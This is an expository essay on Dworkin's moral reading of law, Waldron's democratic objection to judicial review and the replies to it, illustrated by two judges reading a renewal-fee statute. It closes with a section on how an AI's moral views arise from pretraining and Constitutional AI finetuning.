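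This doesn't mean that participation outweighs other rights. Waldron (1998), in *Participation*, considers a majority that votes to limit the free exercise of religion. He denies that letting the vote stand ranks the right to participate above religious freedom, because the citizens disagree about how far religious freedom extends, and the right to participate concerns who should settle that disagreement.

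Dworkin often said that rights "trump" majority decisions. According to *Waldron and Dworkin on Judicial Review* (2024), Waldron answers that when a court strikes down a law, it is the judges' opinion about a right that trumps the majority's.

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had objected to rule by judges on more personal grounds in his 1958 lectures, *The Bill of Rights*. He said he would find it irksome to live under "a bevy of Platonic Guardians", the philosopher-rulers of Plato's *Republic*, even if he knew how to choose them. Hand knew that his own vote decided almost nothing, but he would miss the sense of taking part in a common venture, which even wise guardians would take from him.

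In "Philosophy and Democracy" (1981), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that philosophers step back from the opinions of their own community to look for truths that hold everywhere. A people, he thought, makes its laws out of its own traditions and arguments, and has the right to do so even if it doesn't reach the philosopher's answer. Philosophers who can't persuade the public might try to persuade judges instead. Walzer feared that the more philosophical principles judges enforced, the less citizens would have left to decide.

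### The core of the case

Waldron's 2006 essay tries to state the argument without the history of any particular country. It applies to a society that meets four assumptions:

1. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, including a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage.
2. Its courts are also in reasonably good order. They hear lawsuits and uphold the rule of law, but they don't represent voters.
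3. Most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. These people disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what the rights are.

Waldron says the argument may not hold if any of these fails, though judicial review might still be a bad idea for other reasons.

He then sorts the reasons for choosing a decision procedure into two kinds. Outcome-related reasons favor a procedure because it is likely to reach the right decision. Process-related reasons favor giving someone a part in the decision, whatever the right decision is. Another passenger on a bus may be a better judge than a parent of whether the parent's child deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to the parent. The complaint about competence is outcome-related, and the complaint about authority is process-related.

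Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost on a question of rights and still thinks the decision was wrong. She asks why these particular people got to decide, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't get more weight. A legislature can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and that majority voting gives her view as much weight as it can while counting every other view equally. A supreme court can answer that an elected president appointed the judges and elected senators confirmed them. Waldron accepts that this answer has some force, but finds it far weaker than the legislature's. Courts also vote, and five justices beat four however good the four's arguments are. But the justices don't represent anyone, so counting their votes equally does nothing to treat citizens as equals.

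Majority voting might still make a court more accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each of nine judges has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 73% of the time. But as Waldron points out, a legislature could invoke the same theorem, and it has many more members. If each of 501 legislators has only a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. Real legislators tend to vote with their parties, so their votes are far from independent and 99% is too high. If each legislator's chance of being right fell below 50%, adding more legislators would make the majority less reliable.

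Defenders of courts usually give other reasons why courts reach better outcomes. Judges see how a law affects a real person, work from a written list of rights, and explain their decisions. Waldron disputes the value of each. He argues that by the time a case reaches a high court, the argument is mostly about the right in the abstract, and advocacy groups may have picked the plaintiff to suit that argument. He adds that a bill of rights often uses vague words because its drafters wanted to avoid settling their disagreements, and that judges' explanations are largely about texts and precedents.

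His best evidence is a comparison of how British legislators and American judges discussed abortion. In 1966, members of Britain's House of Commons debated the status of the fetus, the choices of pregnant women and the proper role of the law. The record is about a hundred pages long, and even the bill's opponents praised how its supporters had listened to them. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* is about fifty pages long, but only a few paragraphs address the moral questions directly.

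This is only one pair of examples, and Waldron picked an unusually good debate, in which the parties had suspended party discipline. He admits that legislators also act in panic and repeat slogans. But he treats this as a departure from how legislatures are supposed to work, whereas courts are supposed to concentrate on text and precedent. That seems fair as a comparison of ideals, but it is less useful to someone choosing between an actual court and an actual legislature that panics often.

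Waldron concludes that the outcome-related reasons are at best inconclusive, which is enough for his case because nearly all the process-related reasons favor the legislature. He grants that if either institution were clearly better at determining what rights people have, this would count very heavily in its favor. So even for Waldron, the complaint about authority succeeds partly because neither institution is clearly more competent. Hutchinson (2008) is more strongly democratic and doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for calling a decision about rights correct. If that is right, arguments about outcomes depend on arguments about process from the start.

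To answer the familiar worry that an unchecked majority will oppress a minority, Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. There are men and women on both sides of the abortion debate, so the outcome of a vote on it doesn't show that one sex has oppressed the other. He is much more concerned about cases where the two groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. A society where this happens regularly doesn't meet his third assumption. Courts may do better in such a society, but only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators. He adds that desegregation in the United States eventually needed the Civil Rights Act as well as court rulings.

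### Two ways of reasoning for a whole society

In the 2009 article, Waldron returns to judges' competence at moral reasoning. He suspects that philosophers admire judges because judicial opinions, like philosophy papers, define their terms, separate the issues and reply to objections. But a judge may have to stop a moral argument halfway because of a precedent, where a philosopher could continue. Waldron thinks legal and moral considerations mix at every stage of a judge's reasoning, a view he calls a version of Dworkin's theory. If so, it makes little sense to judge this reasoning by the standards of pure moral argument.

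Waldron doesn't regard the mixture as a fault. Judges decide on behalf of millions of people with different views, so they shouldn't reason as though nobody had decided anything before. By working from earlier decisions, a judge stays consistent with how the society has treated other people in similar situations, and Waldron says judges are very good at this. Legislators also reason for a whole society, but they take up the question afresh. Hundreds of them can put forward their own moral views, and then they vote as equals.

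Waldron prefers the judges' approach when a society has already committed itself to an answer and needs to apply it consistently. But he argues that abortion, affirmative action and limits on campaign spending are "watershed" issues, major choices that any modern society has to face. A bill of rights is relevant to these issues but doesn't settle them, and he wants legislators to decide them on their merits. He sees some value in letting a court warn the legislature that its decision may conflict with an earlier commitment, but he would not give the court a veto.

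Waldron is also wary of people who want judges to follow their consciences. Many of his students condemn the nineteenth-century American judges who thought slavery was wrong but enforced the fugitive slave laws. He suspects that modern commentators would be less keen on judicial conscience if the judge were a sincere racist, or an opponent of abortion who refused to apply *Roe*.

Critics raise these questions mostly about common-law systems such as those of Britain and the United States, where judges discuss their reasons at length. In *Refining the question about judges' moral capacity*, Waldron (2008) argues that the questions apply equally to civil-law systems, which rely more on legal codes. He would like civil-law judges to be more candid about their moral reasoning, which the technical form of their judgments hides.

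### Why moral truth doesn't settle who decides

A defender of judges might say that some moral views are simply true, so a judge who acts on them isn't imposing a personal preference. This would weaken Bork's argument, because he assumes that nobody can rank the couple's wish above the electric company's on principle. It would weaken Waldron's much less, because he allows that questions about rights may have right answers. Waldron set out his reply in *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* (1992) and returned to it in *Law and Disagreement*.

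Suppose charging people $200 for nearly nothing is objectively wrong, whatever the lease says. Ben believes this and Ana doesn't, and they are equally confident. The truth can affect the case only through what the judge believes. If both try to follow the moral truth, Ben will forbid the fee and Ana will allow it, just as they would if there were no moral truth. Waldron, in a passage quoted in *Waldron and Dworkin on Judicial Review*, denies that the existence of right answers could "validate any particular person's or any particular judge's moral beliefs".

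The democratic objection would be weaker if people agreed on how to tell whose moral beliefs are true. Doctors also act on their beliefs, but other people can learn which doctors to trust by seeing whether their patients recover. People disagree about how to test moral beliefs as well as about which ones are true. *Waldron and Dworkin on Judicial Review* argues that Dworkin accepted this too. He insisted that moral questions have right answers, but held that nobody can check those answers independently of their own convictions.

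Someone could still argue from moral truth by pointing to general facts about institutions, such as judges' freedom from reelection campaigns, as reasons to expect judges to find the truth more often than legislators, whatever it turns out to be. Waldron takes this argument seriously because people on both sides of the abortion debate could accept it. But it needs evidence about how reliable courts and legislatures are, which the claim that moral truth exists doesn't provide. Moral objectivity therefore has some relevance, since there has to be a truth for courts to be reliable about, but it doesn't by itself show that judges should decide.

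### From striking down statutes to interpreting them

Waldron limits his attack to strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute that plainly covers the case, or can modify its effect to protect rights in ways the statute doesn't envisage. Under weak review, the legislature makes the final decision. British courts, for example, can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force unless Parliament changes it. New Zealand's courts must prefer a reading consistent with the country's Bill of Rights whenever a statute can be read that way. Waldron classes this as even weaker review. The New Zealand rule comes close to giving ordinary statutes a moral reading, though the legislature told the courts to read them this way.

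Waldron leaves open whether his argument extends to cases where courts review what officials have done under very old statutes, or under statutes that need extensive interpretation. Several colleagues urged him to consider such cases. He replies in a footnote that more needs to be said, and that the extension might be either an attractive application of his argument or a reductio ad absurdum of it.

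Waldron is also sympathetic to law as integrity. *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (Waldron 2019) treats it as a way for political opponents to live under the same law. A statute stays in force after the party that passed it loses power. On his account, integrity requires the new majority to treat its opponents' past victories as principles that belong to everyone, and it can expect its opponents to do the same when it loses. He regrets that Dworkin said so little about integrity in his later work.

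A critic who used Waldron's argument against Ben would first have to show that the statute leaves open a moral question that citizens have a right to settle as equals. What landlords owe tenants seems to be such a question. Waldron rejects the defense that judges merely enforce what the people decided when they adopted a bill of rights, because the bill's abstract words don't settle what people disagree about. The critic could say the same about the statute's word "unfair". But the legislature may have chosen that word so that courts would work out the details, in which case it gave Ben some authority. It's less clear that it gave him any if the legislators chose the word because they couldn't agree.

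The critic also needs a better alternative, since Waldron holds that legitimacy is partly comparative. A court that strikes down a statute could have left the legislature's decision in place, but the legislature made no decision about renewal fees, and Ben has to rule on the dispute between the landlord and tenants. The critic must propose another method of interpretation, perhaps one based on the legislators' purpose, that relies less on Ben's own morality. If every workable method relied on it equally, the critic's objection would be to vague statutes rather than to Ben's method.

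Legislators who dislike Ben's reading can also reverse it by passing a new law, which is usually called legislative override. Waldron rejects the similar defense of judicial review that people who dislike a ruling can amend the bill of rights, because amendment usually takes more than a simple majority. A simple majority can usually change an ordinary statute, but Ben's reading stands until enough legislators find time to deal with it. Canadian legislatures can shield a law from much of the country's rights charter, but they rarely do, so Waldron counts Canada's system as strong review. By the same reasoning, a power to correct judges' readings of statutes would matter little if legislatures hardly ever used it.

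The democratic objection is harder to make about precedents. Judges made most of the law of negligence, so a judge who gives it a moral reading usually isn't overriding anyone's vote. Waldron himself remarks that the fairness of majority rule doesn't help much with common-law adjudication. A judge who followed the old cases mechanically would still be applying the moral views of earlier judges. The critic would have to object to judge-made law in general, or rely on the legislature's failure to change the old rules.

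The argument needs the least adaptation when a judge departs from a statute's clear words, which Solum thinks *Law's Empire* sometimes requires. A judge who did this to protect someone's rights would modify the statute's effect in a way the legislature never envisaged. That fits Waldron's definition of strong judicial review, even if the judge calls it interpretation.

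## Replies to the democratic objection

Dworkin answered an early form of the democratic objection in 1975, at the end of "Hard Cases" (reprinted in Nino's 1992 anthology *Rights*). In his version, reasonable people disagree about political morality, so a judge who decides by personal conviction acts unfairly and undemocratically. This version combines the complaint about personal values with the complaint about authority, and Dworkin answers the first much better than the second.

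Other defenders of judges have since offered their own replies. Some of these would apply to anyone who gives the law a moral reading, while others apply only to someone with a judge's appointment, colleagues and duties.

### Whose morality does Hercules enforce?

Dworkin distinguishes two ways an official can rely on an opinion. A judge who doubts that moral questions have answers might strike down a ban on abortion just because he favors abortion. Dworkin finds this offensive, since the judge treats the fact that he has a preference as a reason. Another judge might strike down the ban because she believes it violates a basic liberty. Dworkin thinks everyone has to rely on some beliefs in this second way. Even a judge who defers to the public when she thinks it is wrong about abortion relies on her own judgment that judges ought to defer.

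A critic who makes the democratic objection has to say which judgments a judge should leave to other people. To show why this is difficult, Dworkin invents Herbert, a judge who accepts Hart's theory and legislates when existing law doesn't settle a case. It makes some sense to ask Herbert to follow majority opinion when he legislates, because on his theory neither party has a right to win yet. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, never legislates but works out what rights the parties already have, which requires him to account for the community's moral traditions as recorded in its laws. Dworkin says Hercules is enforcing community morality, meaning the moral commitments that a community's laws and institutions presuppose.

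Community morality can conflict with the judge's own views, as it did for Dworkin's pro-consumer judge. It can also conflict with public opinion. If every adequate justification of the Supreme Court's past decisions about liberty contains a principle strong enough to protect abortion, Hercules must protect it even if most people want a ban. Dworkin describes this conflict as an inconsistency within the community's morality.

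Dworkin gives two reasons for not simply asking the public what its morality requires. A poll can show that people disapprove of abortion, but not that they have considered what the constitution's idea of dignity implies when courts apply it consistently. And if people have considered this and reached the wrong answer, a judge who follows them denies one party something it has a right to. Dworkin also sees no reason to settle hard legal questions by popular vote when judges don't settle easy ones that way.

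This defense is weakest when two accounts of community morality fit the record equally well. In Dworkin's own example, the liberty decisions make sense only if people have a right to dignity, but they don't settle whether dignity includes control over one's own pregnancy. Hercules then has to use his own understanding of dignity. Dworkin says it would be "silly to deny that this is a political decision", and accepts that judges from different subcultures would make it differently.

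Dworkin thinks asking what dignity requires differs from asking whether women ought to have a right to abortion. His imaginary judge, Hercules, might consider dignity unimportant and vote to remove it from the constitution if he could, but he could still study how people who care about dignity use the idea. They agree, for instance, that treating someone as your servant when you don't employ them offends that person's dignity. Hercules would look for a theory that explains such clear cases, perhaps that people lose dignity when others force them to devote much of their lives to someone else's concerns. That theory might protect abortion even if Hercules's own morality would not.

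The outsider's method is probably the best part of the defense. It turns part of the moral question into a question about what other people believe, which third parties can check. But Dworkin expects judges to need it rarely, because they usually share the values in their own law. When they share those values, he says, their personal convictions become their most reliable guide to the community's morality. The losing party would then find it hard to tell a judge who enforces community morality from one who enforces her own.

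The judges Ana and Ben prefer different readings of the statute. Both readings fit the precedents well enough, and both judges would sincerely say that they were enforcing the community's morality and not their own. Dworkin could insist that one of them is wrong about the community's morality, but the tenants would still win or lose depending on which judge they got.

The "Hard Cases" defense answers most of the complaint about personal values, since judges have to give up convictions that the record contradicts. It doesn't answer the complaint where the record leaves the question open. On competence, Dworkin argues briefly that we have no reason to think any other group is better at moral argument, and that if one is, we should choose different judges rather than a different method. Waldron's comparison of Parliament and the Supreme Court on abortion gives some reason to doubt this argument.

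Dworkin's one good point about authority is that somebody has to decide a lawsuit. The landlord and the tenants need a ruling and can't wait for a referendum. This justifies letting Ben decide their dispute, but it does less to justify letting his moral reading bind every other landlord and tenant in the state, as it may if his ruling becomes a precedent. This argument also works only for courts, whereas any careful reader of the law could claim to be following community morality.

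### Choosing a method without relying on values

A critic might ask Ben to use a method that keeps his values out of the decision, such as following the statute's original meaning or ruling for the landlord whenever the law is in doubt. A common reply is that choosing between such methods requires a moral argument. David Brink (*APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law*, 2015) suspects that Dworkin would have said this about any proposal to make interpretation less controversial, though Brink isn't sure Dworkin ever addressed the problem directly.

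On Brink's account, Scalia defended original meaning by arguing that a legislature enacts only the words of a law, so a judge who looks beyond what the words originally meant is unfaithful to democracy. This argument rests on a political value, and someone who cared more about just results could reject it. Restraint also has moral drawbacks. Brink points out that methods designed to avoid controversy tend to favor majorities and therefore to protect individual rights too little.

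Dworkin also argued that Scalia's premise supports the moral reading. The framers of the Eighth Amendment may have been thinking of punishments like burning at the stake, but the words they enacted forbid cruel punishments in general. Being faithful to those words means working out which punishments are cruel, whether or not the framers would have listed them. Brink compares this to an old statute that requires special handling for toxic substances. A court should apply it using current evidence about which chemicals are toxic, not just to the chemicals legislators believed were toxic decades ago.

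The comparison does show that a general word can commit a legislature to more than its members had in mind. It is less useful against Waldron, because chemists have accepted tests that can mostly settle whether something is toxic, and nobody has an accepted test for cruelty or unfairness. Legislators who write "unfair" into a law leave the question to people who will probably disagree about it as much as the legislators did.

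Even if every method of interpretation needs a moral defense, some methods may rely on the interpreter's values more than others. Suppose two sisters both want their late mother's piano and agree to toss a coin. They need some reason to think a coin toss is fair, and a philosopher could dispute that reason. But the result of the toss doesn't depend on what either sister thinks she deserves.

Interpretation can work similarly. Suppose a state's courts hear 500 disputes about renewal fees, and judges follow the rule that the landlord wins unless every plausible reading of the statute forbids the fee. The rule needs a moral defense, but only once. Ana and Ben would then decide most of the cases the same way, though they might sometimes disagree about which readings are plausible. If they instead ask which reading is morally best, their values can change the result in any of the cases.

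A rule under which tenants lose every doubtful case favors landlords, but it is closer to neutral between judges, because it makes little difference which one hears the case. Critics who worry about judges' personal values mainly need neutrality between judges. The public can also notice and debate a single choice of method more easily than 500 separate moral judgments, and a legislature can make that choice itself, as New Zealand's did when it told courts to prefer readings consistent with its Bill of Rights.

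Reading a law by its original meaning would limit the influence of judges' values less than this rule does, because judges would still have to decide how a word like "unfair" applies. How much a method limits that influence also depends on the law's wording.

The lack of a neutral method is a good answer to anyone who demands that judges rely on no values. This answer applies equally to every interpreter, judge or not, and has no bearing on competence. It also doesn't address the complaint about authority, because the case for letting citizens decide as equals is itself a moral one.

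### Democracy as equal status

Many defenders of judicial review concede that it is undemocratic but say that rights matter more. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, a lecture published in 1990, Dworkin thinks they concede too much because they misunderstand what democracy is.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of collective action. When currency traders drive up the price of the yen, he calls the action statistical, because "the market" is only shorthand for many separate trades. When an orchestra plays a symphony, he calls the action communal, because each musician intends to contribute to the orchestra's performance, and separate recitals would not add up to a symphony. On a statistical view of democracy, government by the people means doing what most individuals want. On a communal view, the people govern together as members of a single body, though each still decides for themselves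 what to believe.

Dworkin's *Freedom's Law* (1996) argues that, on the communal view, a majority can bind people only if they are real members of the community. Membership requires that they have a share in the community's decisions, that other members take their interests seriously, and that the community not dictate their fundamental ethical convictions. A despised minority might have the vote and still have little reason to accept what the majority decides. A constitutional right that protects that minority from contempt helps give the majority's other decisions their authority, so Dworkin doesn't regard the right as a limit on democracy.

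The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely had made a narrower argument of this kind. A right to free speech restricts legislatures, but elections mean little without it, so judges who enforce it support democracy. Ely thought the argument didn't cover a right to abortion, because people who lose a vote on abortion may have lost a fair contest. Dworkin's wider idea of membership lets him include more rights.

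In *Freedom's Law*, Dworkin says that democracy neither requires giving judges the last word nor rules it out. He also wants legislators to read the constitution morally, although The New Republic's *Earl Warren Is Dead* observes that judges get the final say.

Waldron agrees that some rights are so basic that no majority could govern legitimately without them, but he thinks people can still object on democratic grounds to having judges enforce them. Dworkin accepts that self-government would suffer if a panel of experts kept replacing the legislature's income tax with a fairer one. This case is nearly the same as that of the economist with the ideal inheritance tax. Dworkin would treat a ruling on the conditions of democracy differently, because a correct ruling makes the community more democratic.

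Suppose a king decrees that women may vote. The country becomes more democratic, but the decree wasn't a democratic decision. Similarly, judges who correctly enforce a condition of democracy can make a country more democratic without their ruling being a democratic decision. People disagree about what equal membership requires, much as they disagree about taxes, so it still matters who decides.

This seems to defeat the claim that nothing is lost when judges decide. Dworkin could still argue that the loss is sometimes worth it, and the king's decree supports that argument. A parliament elected only by men can't appeal to equal participation when it refuses women the vote. A majority vote can't fairly settle who gets to take part unless the right people are already voting. The argument weakens as a right gets further from participation. Dworkin's third condition, about ethical convictions,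 is quite far from it, and Waldron doubts that condition anyway.

Latham (2018), in *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy*, accepts Dworkin's interpretive method but objects that he didn't apply it to legislatures. Dworkin sees giving each citizen one vote as an expression of their equality, but he treats legislatures only as tools for getting good results. Latham argues that a representative assembly also expresses an ideal, that public argument open to everyone should steer the government. If that's right, democracy loses something when a court overrules a legislature, even if the court decides correctly and everyone keeps the vote.

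Dworkin also defends judicial review by its results. He claims that it has made the United States more just. Waldron replies that nobody can rerun American history without it. The courts helped to end segregation, but they also struck down about 150 labor laws between 1885 and 1930. Dworkin also claims that court cases improve public debate. He says Americans learned from the abortion litigation to distinguish whether abortion is wrong from whether the government may forbid it. Waldron answers that British writers handled the same distinction well when they argued about the 1957 Wolfenden Report on homosexuality, without having learned it from a court. The evidence on both claims is mostly a few chosen examples, so it doesn't settle the complaint about competence.

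Dworkin's account of democracy is the most direct answer to the complaint about authority, but it would rarely help Ben. A tenant who has to pay a $200 renewal fee can still be an equal member of the community. The account might help a judge who refused to read the statute as letting landlords charge higher fees to an ethnic minority. If a correct result is enough to make a decision democratic, a king's correct decision is as democratic as a judge's, so Dworkin needs a further reason to leave the decision to judges.

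### Waluchow and the community's considered commitments

In *Constitutions as Living Trees*, the Canadian legal philosopher Wil Waluchow (2005) defends charters of rights against Waldron and others, and looks for a way to enforce rights without relying on judges' own morality. The title comes from the case that opened Canada's Senate to women, in which the court compared the constitution to a living tree. In his view, judges develop a charter gradually, as they do the common law, so nobody has to know in advance what equality will require in every future case.

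A charter that judges can develop partly answers Waldron's charge that people who put rights in a constitution are too sure of their own views and too suspicious of their fellow citizens, because people can adopt such a charter without being so certain. Waluchow also sees nothing insulting in citizens recognizing the limits of their own judgment and asking a body with fewer distractions to review their decisions.

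Waluchow proposes that judges should apply what he calls the community's constitutional morality. His later book, *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), distinguishes the moral opinions people happen to hold from the commitments they would keep after reflection. He argues that judges should enforce those commitments when the community's constitutional law and practice express them. In early 2005, for example, a Canadian might have opposed same-sex marriage while holding other beliefs about equality that, on reflection, supported it. Courts in several provinces had by then held that restricting marriage to opposite-sex couples violated the Charter's guarantee of equality.

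Waluchow's proposal resembles the account of community morality in "Hard Cases", but it gives judges' own moral views a smaller role. Hercules chooses the reading he considers morally best among those that fit, whereas Waluchow's judge asks what the community is committed to, even where the judge would prefer a different commitment.

The difficulty comes when a community's commitments conflict. Suppose 70% of people in Ana and Ben's state think everyone should keep to the terms they sign, and 70% support a law that makes banks refund charges for services they never provided. At least 40% must hold both views, and the renewal fee brings the two into conflict. After reflection, these people might decide that signed terms don't bind anyone who gets nearly nothing in return, or that banks are a special case. Either answer would make their views consistent. A judge who says which they would choose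 is predicting the result of reflection that hasn't happened, and Ana and Ben may well predict different results.

Waldron objects more broadly that people disagree about rights too deeply for any shared morality to settle the cases that matter. This is probably too pessimistic for many cases, since people who disagree about a principle often agree about its consequences. Where he is right, though, the judge has to construct the shared commitment as well as discover it.

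Waluchow's proposal answers the complaint about personal values better than Dworkin's defense does, because other people can dispute a judge's claims about the community with evidence. It also partly answers the complaint about authority, since the commitments are supposed to be the citizens' own. But a citizen who still disagrees may not accept a judge's account of what she really believes. The interpreter need not be a judge, but would need to know the community well.

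Waluchow points out that judicial review needn't give judges the final say. His example is Canada, where legislatures can shield a law from the Charter for renewable periods of five years, though they rarely do. This check on judges comes from the legislature's power, not from how judges reason.

### Disagreement about who should decide

In *Taking disagreement seriously*, Enoch finds central difficulties in both Waldron's general political philosophy and his case against judicial review. One difficulty in the general philosophy is that people disagree about decision procedures as well as rights. If disagreement about rights is a reason for judges not to impose their view of rights, disagreement about procedures looks like a reason for Waldron not to impose majority rule. Waldron himself says, in a passage Waluchow quotes, that it looks like "disagreement all the way down".

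Waldron sometimes suggests that majority voting is the only procedure that avoids favoring one controversial idea of equal respect over another. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, replies that majority rule itself favors one of these ideas. If someone thinks equal respect requires judges to protect certain rights, taking that power from judges isn't a neutral compromise. According to Eisgruber, Waldron later admits that majority rule isn't neutral and concludes that people choosing a procedure are in a "legitimacy-free zone" and must be pragmatic. Eisgruber thinks this conclusion is unnecessary, because people can still argue for the procedure they think is best, knowing that others will disagree.

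The objection succeeds against any attempt to derive majority rule from disagreement alone. Waldron can still argue that citizens should govern themselves on questions of justice because they are equals. Eisgruber finds this argument powerful but disputes the next step, from self-government to the supremacy of legislatures.

Eisgruber argues that if judicial review is illegitimate because it doesn't give every citizen a vote on the final decision, then so is Congress. Legislatures are small, elite bodies. In 2002, Congress had 535 members for a population of more than 260 million, and most Americans had no realistic chance of joining it. Citizens can vote legislators out, but Eisgruber replies that the public acts differently when it votes. Voters choose among a few candidates, in secret, without giving reasons, and they know that a single ballot will almost never matter. They may vote for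 whatever makes them richer, whereas a juror who decided a case on that basis would be breaking the rules.

Eisgruber concludes that judges may sometimes represent the people better on moral questions. Federal judges serve for life, and Supreme Court justices already have what most American lawyers would consider the best job available, so they have little to gain personally from a ruling. Elected politicians also choose judges partly for their political views, which usually keeps those views within the mainstream. He compares the courts to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which is protected from electoral pressure so that it can serve voters better.

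Waldron answers this kind of argument by saying that appointment by elected politicians gives judges a much weaker claim than election gives legislators. Eisgruber's point about self-interest is also limited, because a judge with nothing to gain can still have strong ideological commitments, and a president who chooses judges for their politics is likely to choose some who do. Eisgruber has at least shown that the difference between courts and legislatures is one of degree, so Ben has a partial answer to the complaint about authority if an elected governor appointed him.

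Richard Fallon, an American constitutional scholar, offers a reply that doesn't require judges to be better than legislators at anything. In "The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review" (2008), he argues that letting a rights violation through is usually a worse mistake than blocking a harmless law, so it makes sense to have two institutions, each able to block a law. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a legislature and a court each miss 20% of the laws that violate rights, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can block a law, only 4% of the violations get through. If each also mistakes 10% of harmless laws for violations, together they block 19% of harmless laws, compared with 10% for the legislature alone.

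Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. American courts' decisions to strike down labor laws would count as mistaken blocks, and they harmed the workers those laws protected. Dworkin thinks the Supreme Court's worst mistakes were failures to strike down laws, while Waldron thinks Dworkin underestimates the damage from the labor cases. Courts and legislatures are also unlikely to make mistakes independently, because judges and legislators often have similar backgrounds and may miss the same violations.

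Defenders of judicial review can use Fallon's reply to answer the complaint about competence, but it doesn't fit Ben's case well. His job is to say what a statute means, and no second institution has already approved or rejected the renewal fee. If he wrongly rules for either the landlord or the tenants, the other side loses money it had a right to, so neither mistake is clearly safer.

Other features of Ben's position limit the harm from a bad moral reading. Brink lists several such limits for federal courts. The Senate has to approve new judges, and retirements slowly bring in different views. Judges on the most important courts sit in groups, so they have to persuade colleagues, and they avoid rulings that nobody would enforce. Ben may sit alone, but he will usually have to explain his decision, the landlord can appeal, and the legislature can pass a new law.

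A retired law professor might read the same statute by the same method as Ben, perhaps more skillfully, and write to tell the tenants that they needn't pay. She can answer the complaint about personal values as well as he can, because she has followed the same precedents and looked for the same community morality. But nobody appointed her, the parties never brought their dispute to her, and no court will hear an appeal from her letter. Her letter is good legal advice that the landlord is free to ignore.

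## Where an AI's moral views come from and how far they shape its legal readings

Ana and Ben formed their views about landlords and tenants over many years, from their families, their reading and the disputes they saw in court. If the landlord's AI agent applied Dworkin's method to the $200 renewal fee, it would also need a view about what landlords owe tenants, and that view would come from its training.

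Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. After "Once upon a", for example, it learns to expect "time". Predicting legal text takes more than knowing common phrases, so the model also learns how judges distinguish one precedent from another and which fees people tend to call unfair. After pretraining, it might complete the sentence "A $200 renewal fee is" as a tenants' union would or as a landlords' association would, because the data includes both kinds of writing.

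In the second stage, finetuning, ratings from people or other AI models change which of these completions the model is likely to produce. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a model rates the completions against a written list of principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, finetuning is why chatbots generally refuse to help people commit crimes and tend to explain their refusals in moral language.

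### Fit as pretraining, justification as finetuning

Caputo, who wrote that article, matches these two stages to Dworkin's two requirements. Fit corresponds to pretraining, because past material limits what a judge or model can plausibly produce next. Justification corresponds to Constitutional AI. Several answers may be consistent with the patterns in the data, and Constitutional AI uses principles to choose among them, much as Hercules chooses the morally best of the readings that fit. Caputo admits that the comparison has to be stylized.

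The comparison between Hercules and pretraining fails most clearly over what counts as fit. Hercules rejected the at-the-scene reading because no principle supported it, but pretraining doesn't test whether a pattern has a principle behind it. Suppose that tenants who brought a lawyer won 80% of past fee disputes and tenants without one won 30%. A model learning to predict the results would do better if it used whether the tenant had a lawyer, even though nobody could offer "a fee is unfair if the tenant has a lawyer" as an interpretation of the statute.

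Developers leave some objectionable text out of the training data, but Caputo distinguishes their judgment about what to include from a model applying principles to the patterns it learns. In an article drafted in 2024 and published in 2025, Caputo argues that models can't do this on their own, especially during pretraining. This is a claim about how pretraining works, so a finished model might still be able to explain what is wrong with the rule about lawyers if asked. Caputo also suggests having a finished model rewrite racist passages in the data before developers train the next model on it. That would add something like Hercules's test of principle, but somebody would have to choose the principles.

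A judge and a model also work from different material. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, has to account for statutes and decisions, which legislatures and courts had the authority to make. Pretraining data includes these, but also angry reviews of landlords, property investors' blogs and repealed laws. Caputo calls models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to treat a subject the way most of their training data does. If most of the text describes a political party as corrupt, the model will too, unless finetuning prevents it.

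Dworkin rejected opinion polls as a way to identify a community's morality. Pretraining is closer to a poll than to the method he had in mind, but it gives more weight to people who publish a lot and none to people who publish nothing. It also draws on text from outside the community, so a model reading an Indiana housing statute has learned in part from what people in London wrote about their landlords.

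The timing also differs, because Hercules tests readings against the precedents in each new case, whereas the agent's training ends before the landlord asks about the fee. If the landlord's lawyer gives the agent the ten earlier decisions, the agent can check how many each reading explains. This is much closer to what Dworkin meant by fit than anything in pretraining. Caputo's comparison therefore seems to explain where a model's convictions come from better than it explains how the model would interpret a particular statute.

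### Principles that leave their meaning to the model

Caputo thinks Anthropic's staff chose the principles for the company's 2023 constitution, since replaced, in a rather Dworkinian way. They borrowed from documents like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because they thought these documents expressed some social consensus, much as Dworkin's judge appeals to the morality of the community.

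Anthropic also had members of the public vote on possible principles in its Collective Constitutional AI project. The resulting constitution kept the statements that a majority supported and left out values held by a smaller group of participants with different views. The press reported in October 2023 that Claude was still using the company's own constitution. Caputo adds that OpenAI had started similar projects, and that neither company had fully incorporated the results into its models when the article came out.

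Whoever chooses the principles, the model still has to interpret them. If a principle requires it to be "fair", its understanding of that word comes largely from how people used it in the pretraining data, the same text from which it learned everything else. The two stages of training are therefore less separate than fit and justification are for Hercules, who can judge between readings of the precedents using a conviction about fairness that he didn't get from them.

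Kundu and colleagues, who worked on Constitutional AI, warned about this in 2023 after testing a single very general principle, that a model should do what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes them as saying that the approach has "a potentially huge problem" because it "simply leaves the interpretation" of the idea to the AI system. They expected the interpretation to reflect a particular culture and probably to vary with language and era. They thought each system's pretraining data would presumably determine it in some complicated way.

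Models have become far more capable since 2023, but this doesn't obviously solve the problem. A more capable model should be better at working out what follows from a given idea of fairness and at detecting when two of its answers conflict. But if the word supports several ideas of fairness, the model still has to start from one of them.

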